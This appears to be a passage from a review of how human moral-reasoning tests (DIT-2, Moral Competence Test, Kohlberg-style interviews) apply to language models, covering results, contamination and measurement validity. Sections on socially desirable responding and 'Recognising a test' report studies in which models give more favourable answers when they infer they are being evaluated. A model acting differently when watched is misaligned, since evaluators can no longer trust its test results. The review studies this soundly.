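Some later models have scored lower than GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored only 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). R1 is far better than GPT-4 at mathematics, so the P score evidently doesn't always rise with general ability.

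### Newer chatbots on the DIT-2

In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave the revised test to four chatbots in the last week of August 2025. Each chatbot took the whole test ten times.

| Chatbot | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | P score | N2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
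| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

"Maintaining norms" is the test's name for Stage 4 considerations. The chatbot scored as post-conventional and "consolidated" in all 40 runs, which means it clearly preferred one kind of consideration to the others. All four average N2 scores are higher than the 53.3 that Rest and colleagues found for people in graduate and professional school.

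Each chatbot's personal-interest, norms and P scores add up to exactly 100. Under the usual scoring, any points given to the meaningless items written in lofty language would lower that total, so the chatbots apparently never ranked one of those items among their top four and were not simply choosing whatever sounded most impressive.

The paper's tables are more reliable than its description of the results. ChatGPT 5 had the lowest personal interest score of the four chatbots, but Han and Chua write that it scored significantly higher than both versions of Claude. The significant differences are in the opposite direction. They also call Claude 4 the most consistent chatbot, which is true of three of the four scores, but on the P score Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 5 varied slightly less from run to run. They attribute Claude 4.1's drop to more frequent alignment adjustments, an explanation the experiment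 did not test.

Because every run used the same prompts, the ten runs can show how much a chatbot's answers vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the wording or order of the items. The 2023 study used 48 versions to test that. The differences between chatbots are statistically significant, but the calculation treats ten runs of one program like ten people. Claude 4 probably scores higher than Claude 4.1 on this version of the test, but five dilemmas in one wording are not enough to conclude that it reasons better about morality.

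### The Moral Competence Test

Medical researchers at the University of Florida and elsewhere gave Lind's test to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 between May and July 2023, with 50 complete runs for each. They were interested in health care, though only one of the test's two dilemmas is medical. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* reports an average C-index of 19.3 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 29.0 for ChatGPT 4.0, with a standard deviation of about 11 for both.

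The researchers describe both averages as "medium" competence. But random answers would average about 22, which also counts as medium, and ChatGPT 3.5 scored slightly below that random average. ChatGPT 4.0 scored almost exactly the same as the medical students in Munich.

The average ratings explain these numbers better than the labels do. In the workers' dilemma, both models disapproved of the break-in. The table shows how they rated the arguments on each side, on a scale from −4 to +4.

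| Stage of the argument | ChatGPT 3.5: for the break-in | ChatGPT 3.5: against | ChatGPT 4.0: for the break-in | ChatGPT 4.0: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.62 | −0.34 | 1.18 |
| 2 | −1.62 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 2.26 |
| 3 | −1.72 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 3.70 |
| 4 | −1.82 | 3.10 | 1.00 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.04 | 3.72 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 3.28 | 2.04 | 3.60 |

ChatGPT 4.0 rated the argument against the break-in higher than the argument for it at every stage. It also rated the Stage 1 argument against the break-in slightly higher than the Stage 5 argument for it. The stage of an argument explains about 31% of the variation in these twelve averages, and the side it supports explains about 63%. Somebody like Clara, who prefers better arguments but also prefers arguments she agrees with, would show the same pattern.

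ChatGPT 3.5 was less partisan. Stage explains about 54% of the variation in its average ratings, and side only 19%. But its individual answers were erratic. Its ratings of the Stage 5 argument against the break-in averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 2.9, so it must have strongly accepted the argument in some runs and strongly rejected it in others. Averaging over 50 runs removes most of this noise, but the C-index includes it because it is calculated separately for each run. At least in this dilemma, the older model's low score seems to come more from inconsistency between one answer and the next than from taking sides.

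In the euthanasia dilemma, both models favoured the doctor's action, and they distinguished less clearly between good and bad arguments. The story has no stated location, and some answers referred to state law instead of the moral question. The researchers acknowledge that Lind designed the MCT to compare groups of people, not to test one respondent repeatedly.

Bajpai, Sameer and Fatima (2025) compared people with ChatGPT and other chatbots, and the people consistently scored higher on the MCT. In an earlier version of the study, *Insights into Moral Reasoning Capabilities of AI*, they concluded that chatbots had not yet reached human-level moral reasoning. Whether people score higher depends heavily on which people are tested. ChatGPT 4.0 scored far higher than the Chinese midwifery students and somewhat higher than the Czech medical and psychology students.

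Bajpai and colleagues also gave the chatbots a questionnaire about which moral concerns people consider important. The chatbots gave more weight to harm and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers think that this pattern reflects how often each value appears in the training data, and that preference tuning may have amplified it. This explanation is plausible and could also apply to the DIT, because many post-conventional items are about fairness and rights, while Stage 4 items are often about authority.

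### When models write their own arguments

The DIT and the MCT supply the arguments. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Kohlberg's interview by asking 13 models for their own answers to six dilemmas, including Heinz's. Each prompt was a plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, or an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages.

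The judges placed 86% of the answers at Stages 5 and 6. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, had an average stage of 5.17, and a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering had the highest average, 6.00. Asking the models to answer as a philosopher raised the average from 5.20 to 5.61, so the choice of prompts explains only a little of the result.

Kasat and colleagues propose that preference tuning taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that leads people to talk that way. They call this "moral ventriloquism". Their main evidence is that the models' distribution of stages is very different from that of human adults, that each model stays at nearly the same stage across dilemmas, and that some models give high-stage justifications for choices the researchers regard as lower-stage.

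#### The judges and the human baseline

The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, and their average ratings were 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. The paper treats this as agreement, but similar averages don't show that the judges agreed about individual answers. If one judge put half the answers at Stage 5 and half at Stage 6, and another did the opposite, both would average 5.5. There were no human raters. All three judges have been through preference tuning, so they may overrate answers that use the vocabulary the researchers suspect is empty. The paper acknowledges this risk and recommends checking the ratings against human ones.

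In the human baseline, about half of adult answers are at Stage 4 and a fifth are at Stages 5 and 6. This baseline comes partly from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people on the internet chose whom a driverless car should spare. A choice without a stated reason can't be assigned a Kohlberg stage. Kasat and colleagues also didn't give their six dilemmas to any people. Most adults may well use less post-conventional language than chatbots, but the baseline can't support precise comparisons.

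The paper measures the gap between models and people with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. One chart shows individual models ranging from about 0.20 to 0.76, but another shows every model above 0.60. The combined percentages for all the models imply a divergence of about 0.36, but combining models can lower the figure, so this does not settle which chart is correct.

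The stage percentages are also inconsistent. The main table puts 10% of the answers at Stage 4, but in the breakdown by model, only Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o gave any Stage 4 answers, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of the total. If the breakdown is right, the models sounded post-conventional in more than the reported 86% of answers. The general finding holds either way, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

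#### Consistency and choices

The average stage ranged only from 5.28, for a dilemma about stolen food, to 5.61, for the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were not responding to the particular problem. Kohlberg would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because he expected a person to reason at the same stage about every dilemma. The models' decisions did vary a great deal between dilemmas. Nearly all the models chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, but nearly all followed it in a dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth. They must have been responding to something in the cases, even if their vocabulary hardly changed.

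The claim that some models' choices don't match their justifications rests on a flawed method, though it would be more serious if it were sound. Justifications and choices were fairly well aligned for most models, but GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had large gaps. The researchers measured these gaps by classifying actions as rule-breaking or rule-following and expecting post-conventional reasoning to go with breaking rules. Kohlberg's theory does not support this expectation, because every stage offers reasons for either choice. A doctor, for example, can tell the truth because the patient has a right to know. Some of the models may have given reasons that did not fit their decisions, but this method would also flag a coherent defence of following a rule.

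#### The role of preference tuning

The study does not compare tuned models with their base models, as one would want in order to show that tuning produced the moral language. It instead uses a version of Qwen3 specialised for programming, which presumably had less moral feedback in training, and reports that this model scored lower. But the model's average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek-R1's and higher than that of six other models, including Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size. It did use a narrower moral vocabulary.

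Kasat and colleagues present ventriloquism as a hypothesis and accept that only evidence about a model's internal workings could establish it. They also mention a problem of circularity. Preference tuning rewards talk of rights, dignity and universal principles, and much the same ideas define Kohlberg's highest stages, so models could score well simply because of this overlap.

DeepSeek-R1's results may be better evidence for the hypothesis than anything in the study itself. Its own arguments averaged above Stage 5, but when it had to choose among ready-made considerations on the DIT, it scored only slightly better than chance. Rest expected the reverse in people, who often recognise a good argument before they can produce one. Somebody who had learned to speak in a certain style without grasping the ideas behind it might well show R1's pattern. R1 is only one model, though, and the two studies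 used different prompts and mostly different dilemmas. R1 might also have had trouble with the DIT's format, as GPT-3 did.

Asking models about their own moral reasoning does not help much in measuring it. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) had models estimate what percentage of their difficult moral decisions they make at each of Kohlberg's stages. A model can answer from general knowledge of the theory, and nobody has a record of its past decisions to check the estimate against.

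### Why the DIT and the MCT give different impressions

Models look more advanced on tests that reward preferring principled considerations than on tests that reward applying the same standard to opposing arguments. Part of this contrast comes from the scales. A C-index of 29 out of 100 is typical of medical students, even though it looks low beside a P score of 56, which is typical of graduate students. GPT-4 did respectably on both tests compared with people. Only the results from Bajpai and colleagues suggest a clear human advantage.

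The contrast also appears within the MCT, so it isn't only a result of testing different models. ChatGPT 4.0 gave Stage 6 arguments an average rating of 2.3 and Stage 2 arguments −0.6. That kind of preference raises scores on the DIT, but the same ratings produced a middling C-index.

Noise can also lower the C-index of a model that would otherwise follow the stages closely, and it seems to have done so for ChatGPT 3.5. It explains less about ChatGPT 4.0, whose ratings in the workers' dilemma were fairly stable. ChatGPT 4.0 scored low there mainly because it preferred arguments for its own conclusion, which Lind would call rationalisation. A defender of the model could reply that if the break-in was wrong, the arguments for it were worse, including those that appeal to rights. Neither the C-index nor the ratings alone can show which explanation is right.

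During training, models may have learned to prefer principles from moral writing in general or from people who rewarded high-minded answers. They may also have seen the test's dilemmas or the theory behind its scoring. Any of these would raise scores on the DIT, so a high P score doesn't show which of them occurred.

The MCT can, however, rule out one simple explanation, that ChatGPT 4.0 rated arguments only by whether they used the language of rights and universal principles. A model that did this would rate the high-stage arguments on both sides highly and the low-stage arguments on both sides poorly, and its C-index would be close to 100, like Anna's. But ChatGPT 4.0's ratings depended heavily on the conclusion an argument supported.

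None of these studies gave both tests to the same model under the same conditions, though doing so would take fairly few resources. Researchers could give a current model each test many times, with the items in different orders, and calculate how much of the variation in its MCT ratings comes from stage, side, order and chance. If side still had a large effect after they accounted for order and chance, they could test whether the model still preferred the same arguments when told to defend the opposite verdict.

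## Have the models already seen the tests?

Psychologists have discussed the Heinz dilemma in print for decades, often with sample answers for each of Kohlberg's stages. According to the UAB Reporter, language models have essentially memorised the internet, including the questions in human moral tests and the commentary on the answers. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data included a test's items, answers or scoring theory, or commentary on them.

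A model could memorise every item on the DIT and still score at chance, because the test has no correct answers of the kind a mathematics exam has. Its points depend on the stage of the considerations a respondent ranks highest. To benefit from having memorised the items, a model would also have to know which ones are post-conventional, or prefer them for some other reason. Preference tuning, for example, may have taught it to favour whatever sounds principled. The model may also recognise a test and answer differently from how it would answer a user. Both tendencies can distort a score, but neither is contamination in the strict sense, because a model can have them without ever having seen the DIT.

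| What the model has learned | Likely effect on the P score | Likely effect on the C-index | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items, such as the Heinz dilemma | Small, unless commentary came with them | Small, perhaps steadier ratings | Ask for missing words, paraphrase, write new dilemmas |
| The scoring theory | Up to the maximum, if the model uses it | Up to 100, if the model uses it | Ask for the scoring key, or for a particular score |
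| A principled-sounding style | Higher | Higher, if style matters more than the verdict | Offer choices that sound equally admirable |
| How to recognise a test | A shift towards whatever the model treats as a good answer | Hard to predict | Add or remove signs of a test |

### Do models remember the items and the scoring?

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models and four psychological questionnaires. Three cover personality, values and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The fourth, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, covers concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty.

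The researchers gave each model the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and asked for the exact wording. They scored each reply by how close its meaning was to that of the real item, where 1 means identical. They also removed the most informative word from each item and asked the model to supply it. Three other tasks tested whether the model knew how the questionnaire is scored: naming the trait an item measures, giving the points for each possible answer, and choosing the answer that would produce a given score.

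| Task | Average model | Average model, moral questionnaire only | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general definition of the trait |
| Supply the missing word (success rate) | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.79 | no clear baseline |
| Name the trait (accuracy, F1) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.33 for guessing |
| Give the points for each answer (average error) | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1.60 or 1.94 for guessing |
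| Hit a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1.73 or 2.17 for guessing |

On average, the models' attempts to reproduce a test item were no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait was. On the moral questionnaire, their attempts were further from the original than the definition was. GPT-5 had clearly memorized much more than the average model.

The models were nearly perfect on one task that tested knowledge of the scoring, but this is weaker evidence of contamination than Han and colleagues suggest. They compare the models with random guessing, but a person who had never seen the questionnaire would also connect a question about cruelty with a concern about harm, especially since the prompt lists the possible traits. To distinguish memorization from reading comprehension, researchers could write new items in the same style and check how much worse the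 models do on them.

But where the knowledge came from matters little to someone who wants to trust the score, because a model that can work out what an item measures can produce almost any result on request. The experiment doesn't show that models adjust their answers this way without being asked.

Han and colleagues did not test the DIT or the MCT. The DIT's considerations are probably less familiar to models than the Heinz story, because the test is not freely available and Tanmay and colleagues had to buy it from the University of Alabama. The same methods would still work. A researcher could ask a model to complete the considerations, say which ones earn points, and then get the highest score it can.

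Existing results suggest that the older models were not simply following a scoring key. On the nine dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues used, a respondent who always ranked post-conventional items highest would have scored 96.7, but GPT-4 averaged 55.7. Rating every argument by its stage would have earned 100 on the MCT, but ChatGPT 4.0 scored 29. Knowledge of the theory may still have raised these scores a little.

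### Published dilemmas and new ones

The simplest check for memorised wording is to change a dilemma's names and sentences but keep its facts, and see whether the score falls. This would miss a model that still recognises the Heinz dilemma after these changes. Translation also changes the wording but keeps the facts. GPT-4 scored much lower on Heinz in Chinese, as we would expect if its English score depended heavily on English commentary about the dilemma, but the translation itself may have lowered the score.

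New dilemmas are a stronger check, and Tanmay and colleagues wrote four of them partly for this reason. One is about Timmy, the engineer with the privacy bug. In another, a teacher named Rajesh can rent a room in a vegetarian neighbourhood only if he hides that he eats meat. In the third, Monica has to decide whether to give a sick friend first authorship of a paper that Monica mostly wrote. In the fourth, a country called Auroria must decide whether to share clean energy with a hostile neighbour. Each of the four researchers wrote one dilemma and its twelve considerations. All four then independently assigned the considerations to stages, and they reworded any they could not agree on.

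If memory explained the models' scores, they should have done better on the five published dilemmas than on the other four, but they did not clearly do so. Most models did well on Timmy's dilemma, which was new, and on the published one about the student newspaper. GPT-4 did worse than most other models on Rajesh's dilemma. Tanmay and colleagues report that no model beat chance on two of the nine dilemmas, and that all models did poorly on the escaped prisoner and the minority job applicant, both published decades ago. GPT-4's average for the prisoner was slightly above chance, so their statement is presumably about the spread of results across prompts.

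These results suggest that publication alone doesn't guarantee a high score, but they can't rule out a substantial benefit. Suppose a model's scores vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 points, a modest assumption for GPT-4, which scored 31, 64 and 87 on three of the published ones. The difference between an average of five dilemmas and an average of four then has a standard error of 20 × √(1/5 + 1/4), or about 13 points. Contamination would have to add roughly 27 points to be distinguishable from chance, and GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 was only 26. With 32 dilemmas in each group, a difference of 10 points would be enough. The 48 prompts per dilemma don't reduce this error, because they only repeat the same story with the options in a different order.

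The new dilemmas may also have been easier. One consideration for Timmy is whether he should follow his conscience and his values of honesty and integrity, and another is whether he will get a bonus. A model can guess which sounds better without remembering the DIT. So new stories protect against memorised items, but not against knowledge of Kohlberg's theory or a tendency to favour principled language. This protection may not last, because the 2023 paper prints all four stories with their considerations, and later models may well have trained on them.

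Researchers can get around the last problem by generating dilemmas from a template. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) used vignettes, short descriptions in which a program varies several features at once. One of their surveys combined features such as a worker's age, occupation, nationality and pay to make 1,296 vignettes. A template for Heinz could vary who is ill, what he would steal, how much the owner would lose and what else he could try. Four options for each would give 256 dilemmas. The hard part would be writing suitable considerations for all of them and checking their stages.

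### Answers that make a good impression

People often give questionnaire answers they think others will approve of, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested how far a questionnaire's format allows models to do this. They had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model completed a personality questionnaire once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make a really good impression.

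When the models rated statements one at a time, the second instruction moved all five personality traits in the desirable direction for all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. The shifts were about as large as those seen when people are told to fake their answers to such a questionnaire. In another format, the models chose the more accurate of two almost equally desirable statements, and only four of the 45 shifts were significant. But the answers in this format reflected the assigned personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because the models gave 30 answers instead of 60.

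Okada and colleagues told the models to make a good impression, so their results show how easily models can do it, not how much they do it by default. The format would still be useful for a moral test. The DIT already makes respondents rank considerations, but it doesn't match them for how admirable they sound. A researcher could have people rate how admirable each consideration sounds, then pair post-conventional considerations with Stage 4 ones that have similar ratings. A model that chose only by how admirable the considerations sound would then favor neither kind. A supporter of Kohlberg might object that post-conventional considerations sound more admirable because they are better, so matching them removes part of what the test should measure.

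Another approach is to hide what a question is about. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models avoid expressing less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them when prompted indirectly. Weeber and colleagues found that indirect questions do not always work. They gave four vignette surveys to eleven models and to about 500 people per survey. Vignettes reduce socially desirable answering in people, who have to judge a whole situation and may not notice which feature the researcher cares about.

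One survey asked people how close a relationship they could imagine with a described person, and they rated Muslims and the unemployed less favourably. Most models also rated the unemployed less favourably, but some rated people from Syria significantly more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine. Tuned models generally gave better ratings to marginalised groups but still showed negative biases in less explicit tasks. Weeber and colleagues suspect that merely mentioning such a group triggers the socially desirable behaviour that models learned in tuning.

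The study by Weeber and colleagues is better evidence about tuning than the one by Kasat and colleagues because it includes base models, in which these effects were weaker. Kasat and colleagues, who tested no base models, found that the type of training had no significant effect on a model's average Kohlberg stage (p = 0.065). Words such as "rights" and "dignity" might trigger approved answers in the same way as the name of a marginalised group, but Weeber and colleagues studied social bias, so someone would have to run the same comparison on moral dilemmas to find out.

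### Recognising a test

Models may give more desirable answers when they can infer that someone is evaluating them. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites experiments in which several families of models did this on personality questionnaires.

The usual way to study this is to compare answers with and without a cue. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence describing the prompt as an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The models then mentioned the possibility of a test more often in their reasoning, and their bias fell sharply. Without the sentence, most models had shown little or no clear sign of suspecting a test. The researchers argue that the models probably hadn't recognised the test without mentioning it, because a model that already knew would have had no reason to change its answers when told. This is convincing for a model that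 was certain, but one that only suspected a test might still behave better when told.

A moral test such as the DIT is harder to study in this way because a story followed by twelve numbered considerations already looks like a test. If an added warning made no difference, the model might have recognised the format from the start. Removing cues would be more informative. A user could write as Timmy, list what his friends and colleagues have told him to think about, and ask which four points matter most. The model would still have to rank twelve considerations, so a large change in its score would be hard to attribute to a different task.

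### Can people fake the DIT?

Defenders of the DIT have good reason to think that people cannot easily raise their scores. Someone who does not understand an advanced argument should not be able to tell that it is advanced. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer as someone with high or low principles of justice would. They could not fake a high score, and Hau took this as support for the view that the test measures what people can understand and not just what they prefer.

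Adults have done better when they had a clearer idea of what to imitate. In 1983, Emler and his colleagues asked people to answer as a radical or a conservative would. Conservatives got higher scores when they answered as radicals, while moderates could move their scores in either direction. McGeorge had found in 1975 that people who simply tried to look good did not consistently raise their scores. Emler argued that they disagreed about what a good answer would be. Replying to later work by Emler in *What does the DIT measure?* (1999), Thoma accepted that researchers can change scores by changing how people approach the test, but denied that this is direct evidence about the test's validity.

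Another reply to the 1983 study, by Thornton and Thornton, is more relevant to language models. They suggested that conservatives might have identified the "radical" considerations by their vague, fancy wording or their criticism of the social order, without understanding the arguments. If so, people can fake a high score by recognising a style. The test's meaningless items would catch someone who chooses anything with long words, but not someone who can tell real post-conventional language from nonsense.

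A language model has read far more of that language than any junior high school student, and probably some descriptions of the scoring too, so it may be able to fake a higher score. Researchers could test this by giving it the DIT with normal instructions, with instructions to aim high, and with instructions to aim low. If the normal score was about the same as the aim-high score, the model might have been aiming high already. A much lower normal score would make that less likely. If the model tried to score higher and failed, as Hau's students did, its score would be better evidence of a limit to its understanding.

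### When does learning become contamination?

It may seem unfair to discount a model's answers because of what it has read. People learn about right and wrong from parents, teachers and books, and nobody calls that cheating. Rest and colleagues count the effect of moral education on DIT scores as evidence that the test is valid. They also report that people's scores are related to how well they recall and reconstruct post-conventional arguments. If students may learn from discussing the Heinz dilemma in class, models should be allowed to learn from reading such discussions.

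This objection is right about most moral discussion. Reading it contaminates the test only to the extent that it improves a model's answers without improving its judgement about the cases the test is supposed to represent. Suppose some training material raises a model's score by 20 points on published dilemmas and by 15 on new dilemmas that involve the same considerations. Then 15 points of the gain look like learning, and the extra five on the published dilemmas look like contamination. The two sets would have to be equally difficult, which researchers could check by giving both to people who have seen neither.

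Researchers could also test the effect directly by training two copies of a small model on the same moral writing, adding the DIT's items and scoring manual to the training data of only one, and giving both copies published and unpublished dilemmas. If the copy trained on the DIT material scored higher only on the published dilemmas, the advantage would be due to memory of the items. If it also scored higher on the unpublished ones, it might have learned either better moral judgement or how to recognise what scores well on the DIT. To find out which, researchers would need a test that does not use Kohlberg's scoring.

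Changing the facts of one familiar story can show which of the two kinds of learning a model has done. Suppose the inventor has agreed to give Heinz the drug tomorrow, and Heinz's wife can safely wait until then. A model that had learned why a life can matter more than property would not defend stealing the drug, but one that had learned only how the discussion usually ends might.

Knowledge of moral theory is the most difficult case because it can be useful both in life and on the test. A philosophy student who reads John Rawls on fairness will probably get a higher DIT score, and she may also notice an unfair rule at work that she would once have accepted. If she reads the scoring manual instead, she learns which considerations earn points. A model can learn both the theory and the scoring from the same web page. Since Rest used specialists in philosophy and political science to anchor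 the top of his scale, the test does little to distinguish someone who has absorbed their ideas from someone who knows which of them to choose.

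## Do the tests measure the same thing in a model as in a person?

Even if a model had never read about Kohlberg, its DIT score could mean something different from the same score in a person. Suppose a hospital ethics committee picks GPT-4 to advise it because the model's P score matches that of graduate students. The committee is assuming that GPT-4 ranked the considerations by what they say, that the rankings add up to a score for a single property, that this property is mature moral judgement, and that mature moral judgement leads to good advice about patients. Construct validity depends on the first three assumptions, while the fourth is a matter of predictive validity.

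Psychologists have spent decades collecting evidence for such claims, but only about people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare testing a model this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but a zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. They adopt a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, the DIT is valid for models only if they have something that counts as maturity of moral judgement and their rankings depend on it.

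Tests written for AI often have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Almost every benchmark had a weakness in its definition, its tasks, its scoring or the claims its makers based on it. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About 38% of the benchmarks reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles large numbers. Similarly, the DIT's considerations are cryptic for people, but a model trained on a lot of political philosophy may easily fill in the missing argument.

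### Do the answers depend on the questions?

A personality inventory may include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, a nervous man might answer 5 and 1. Another respondent, who tends to agree with any statement, might answer 4 and 4. Subtracting the second answer from the first, halving the result and adding the midpoint of 3 gives an estimate of nervousness, which is 5 for the man and 3 for the other respondent. Averaging the two answers and subtracting 3 gives an estimate of the tendency to agree, which is 0 for the man and 1 for the other respondent.

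Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 models and 20,993 people. People who rated the worried statements higher tended to rate the calm ones lower, with a correlation of −0.82. Models that rated the worried statements higher tended to rate the calm ones higher too, with a correlation of +0.68. If only the trait and the bias matter, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, where ρ is the correlation, which is 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five personality traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same number to every item. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

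These were tests of personality and attitudes to risk, so the percentages may not hold for moral tests. The DIT and the MCT are also better protected than many questionnaires against a habit of agreeing or giving high ratings. A respondent can't rank every consideration first, so a habit of agreeing does not affect the P score. Adding a point to every rating does not change N2, which subtracts one average from another, or the C-index, which uses only differences from the respondent's own average. It can change both scores if the ratings reach the end of the scale. Neither test protects against a preference for certain positions in a list, as GPT-3's rankings showed, so researchers have to shuffle the items.

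Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested reliability more directly in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). They gave 17 models three established questionnaires, one on sexism, one on racism and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and counted how many answers stayed the same after a change that should not matter. Rewording the items had little effect on consistency, and most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. The new wording was not in any training data, so this result also reduces the worry about contamination.

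Reversing the order of the answer options was much more disruptive. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism questionnaire, about what random choice would produce. Both are small models, but most of the others were also far from fully consistent. Even ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon changed some answers, though most models kept at least three-quarters of their answers. A moral score based on one fixed order of options may therefore depend a good deal on that order.

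### Do the items belong together?

Psychologists add up the answers to a questionnaire because they think that one underlying property influences all of them. They check this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. In the simplest version, the rating of item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

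where $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the property, $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading, or how strongly the property affects the answer, $\alpha_i$ is the item's baseline, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise.

Suppose respondents rate the statement "People affected by a rule should have a say in it," and $\xi$ is their concern for fair procedure. For people, the baseline and the loading are both 1, so a woman with a concern of 3 gives a rating of about 4. A model with the same concern and loading but a baseline of 2 gives a rating of about 5, so it wrongly appears more concerned than she is. If the model's loading were zero, its rating would not depend on its concern.

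A test has measurement invariance between two groups if respondents with the same level of the property it measures give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists usually check this in steps, testing whether the same items cluster together in both groups, then whether the loadings match, then whether the baselines match. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers can interpret a difference in average scores as a real difference in the property only if all three checks pass. Interpreting equal scores as equal levels of the property requires the same checks. Tanmay and colleagues compared GPT-4 with graduate students by their average P scores, which can't establish that a score of 55 means the same thing for both.

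Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality item about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in the answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only 6%. They conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality.

However, one weakness of the comparison is that the GPT-4 sample was 100 runs of the same model, which differed because of random sampling. Even if GPT-4 had a personality, there would be little reason for random differences between its runs to reflect it. One person who took the test 100 times would probably not reproduce the pattern found in 470 different people either. The experiment is a good reason not to treat repeated runs as a population, but it is weaker evidence about the test.

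A fairer check of the DIT would test whether, among many separately trained models, those that score high on the Heinz dilemma also score high on the student newspaper dilemma. GPT-4's scores of 64 and 87 can't show this, because a dilemma can be easier for everyone. Finding enough independent models would be difficult, since many are variants of the same few base models. Even if scores on the dilemmas were correlated, the reason might have little to do with morality. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a study of 50 models and 45 questionnaires, identifies one dominant dimension along which models differ across many psychological subjects, and scores on moral dilemmas might follow it too.

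### Who is taking the test?

A person's DIT score clearly describes that person's moral judgement, but a language model's score could describe the weights, the assistant persona that the developers trained, or one particular prompt and sample. Suppose the same weights score 65 when prompted to answer as a hospital chaplain and 35 when prompted to answer as a ruthless insurance executive. An actor could also play both parts, but he has his own views outside those roles. A model's closest equivalent is how it answers without an assigned role, which depends on preference tuning and on any instructions from the company running the service.

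Moral tests often give the model a human role. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, objects that researchers put models in the place of a human decision-maker, with prompts such as "your mother is terminally ill". A model has no mother, so its answer may describe what it would advise, what a typical person would do, or what a character in a story would say. The Heinz dilemma partly avoids this problem because the model judges what someone else should do.

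People's scores change less than models' scores when questions are reworded or asked in another language. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), people's answers to differently worded personality questions had an agreement of 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 would mean identical results. The four models were generally less consistent. According to *AIPsychoBench* (2025), multilingual people typically get consistent results on the same scale in different languages, but GPT-4's P score varied with the language of the test.

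Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual respondent. They left out factor analysis because it is unclear what would count as a proper sample of models. Libert and colleagues instead treat the whole deployed system as the respondent, including the sampling settings, the tools and the software around the model. They suggest that researchers could still compare models in general by averaging over a representative set of such systems.

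The sensible choice depends on what the score is for. The ethics committee should test the system it would use, with the hospital's instructions and patient records in the prompt. A researcher who wants to describe GPT-4 in general should test it in many settings and report how much the scores differ. Neither result would fit Kohlberg's theory well, because he considered a stage a lasting feature of one person.

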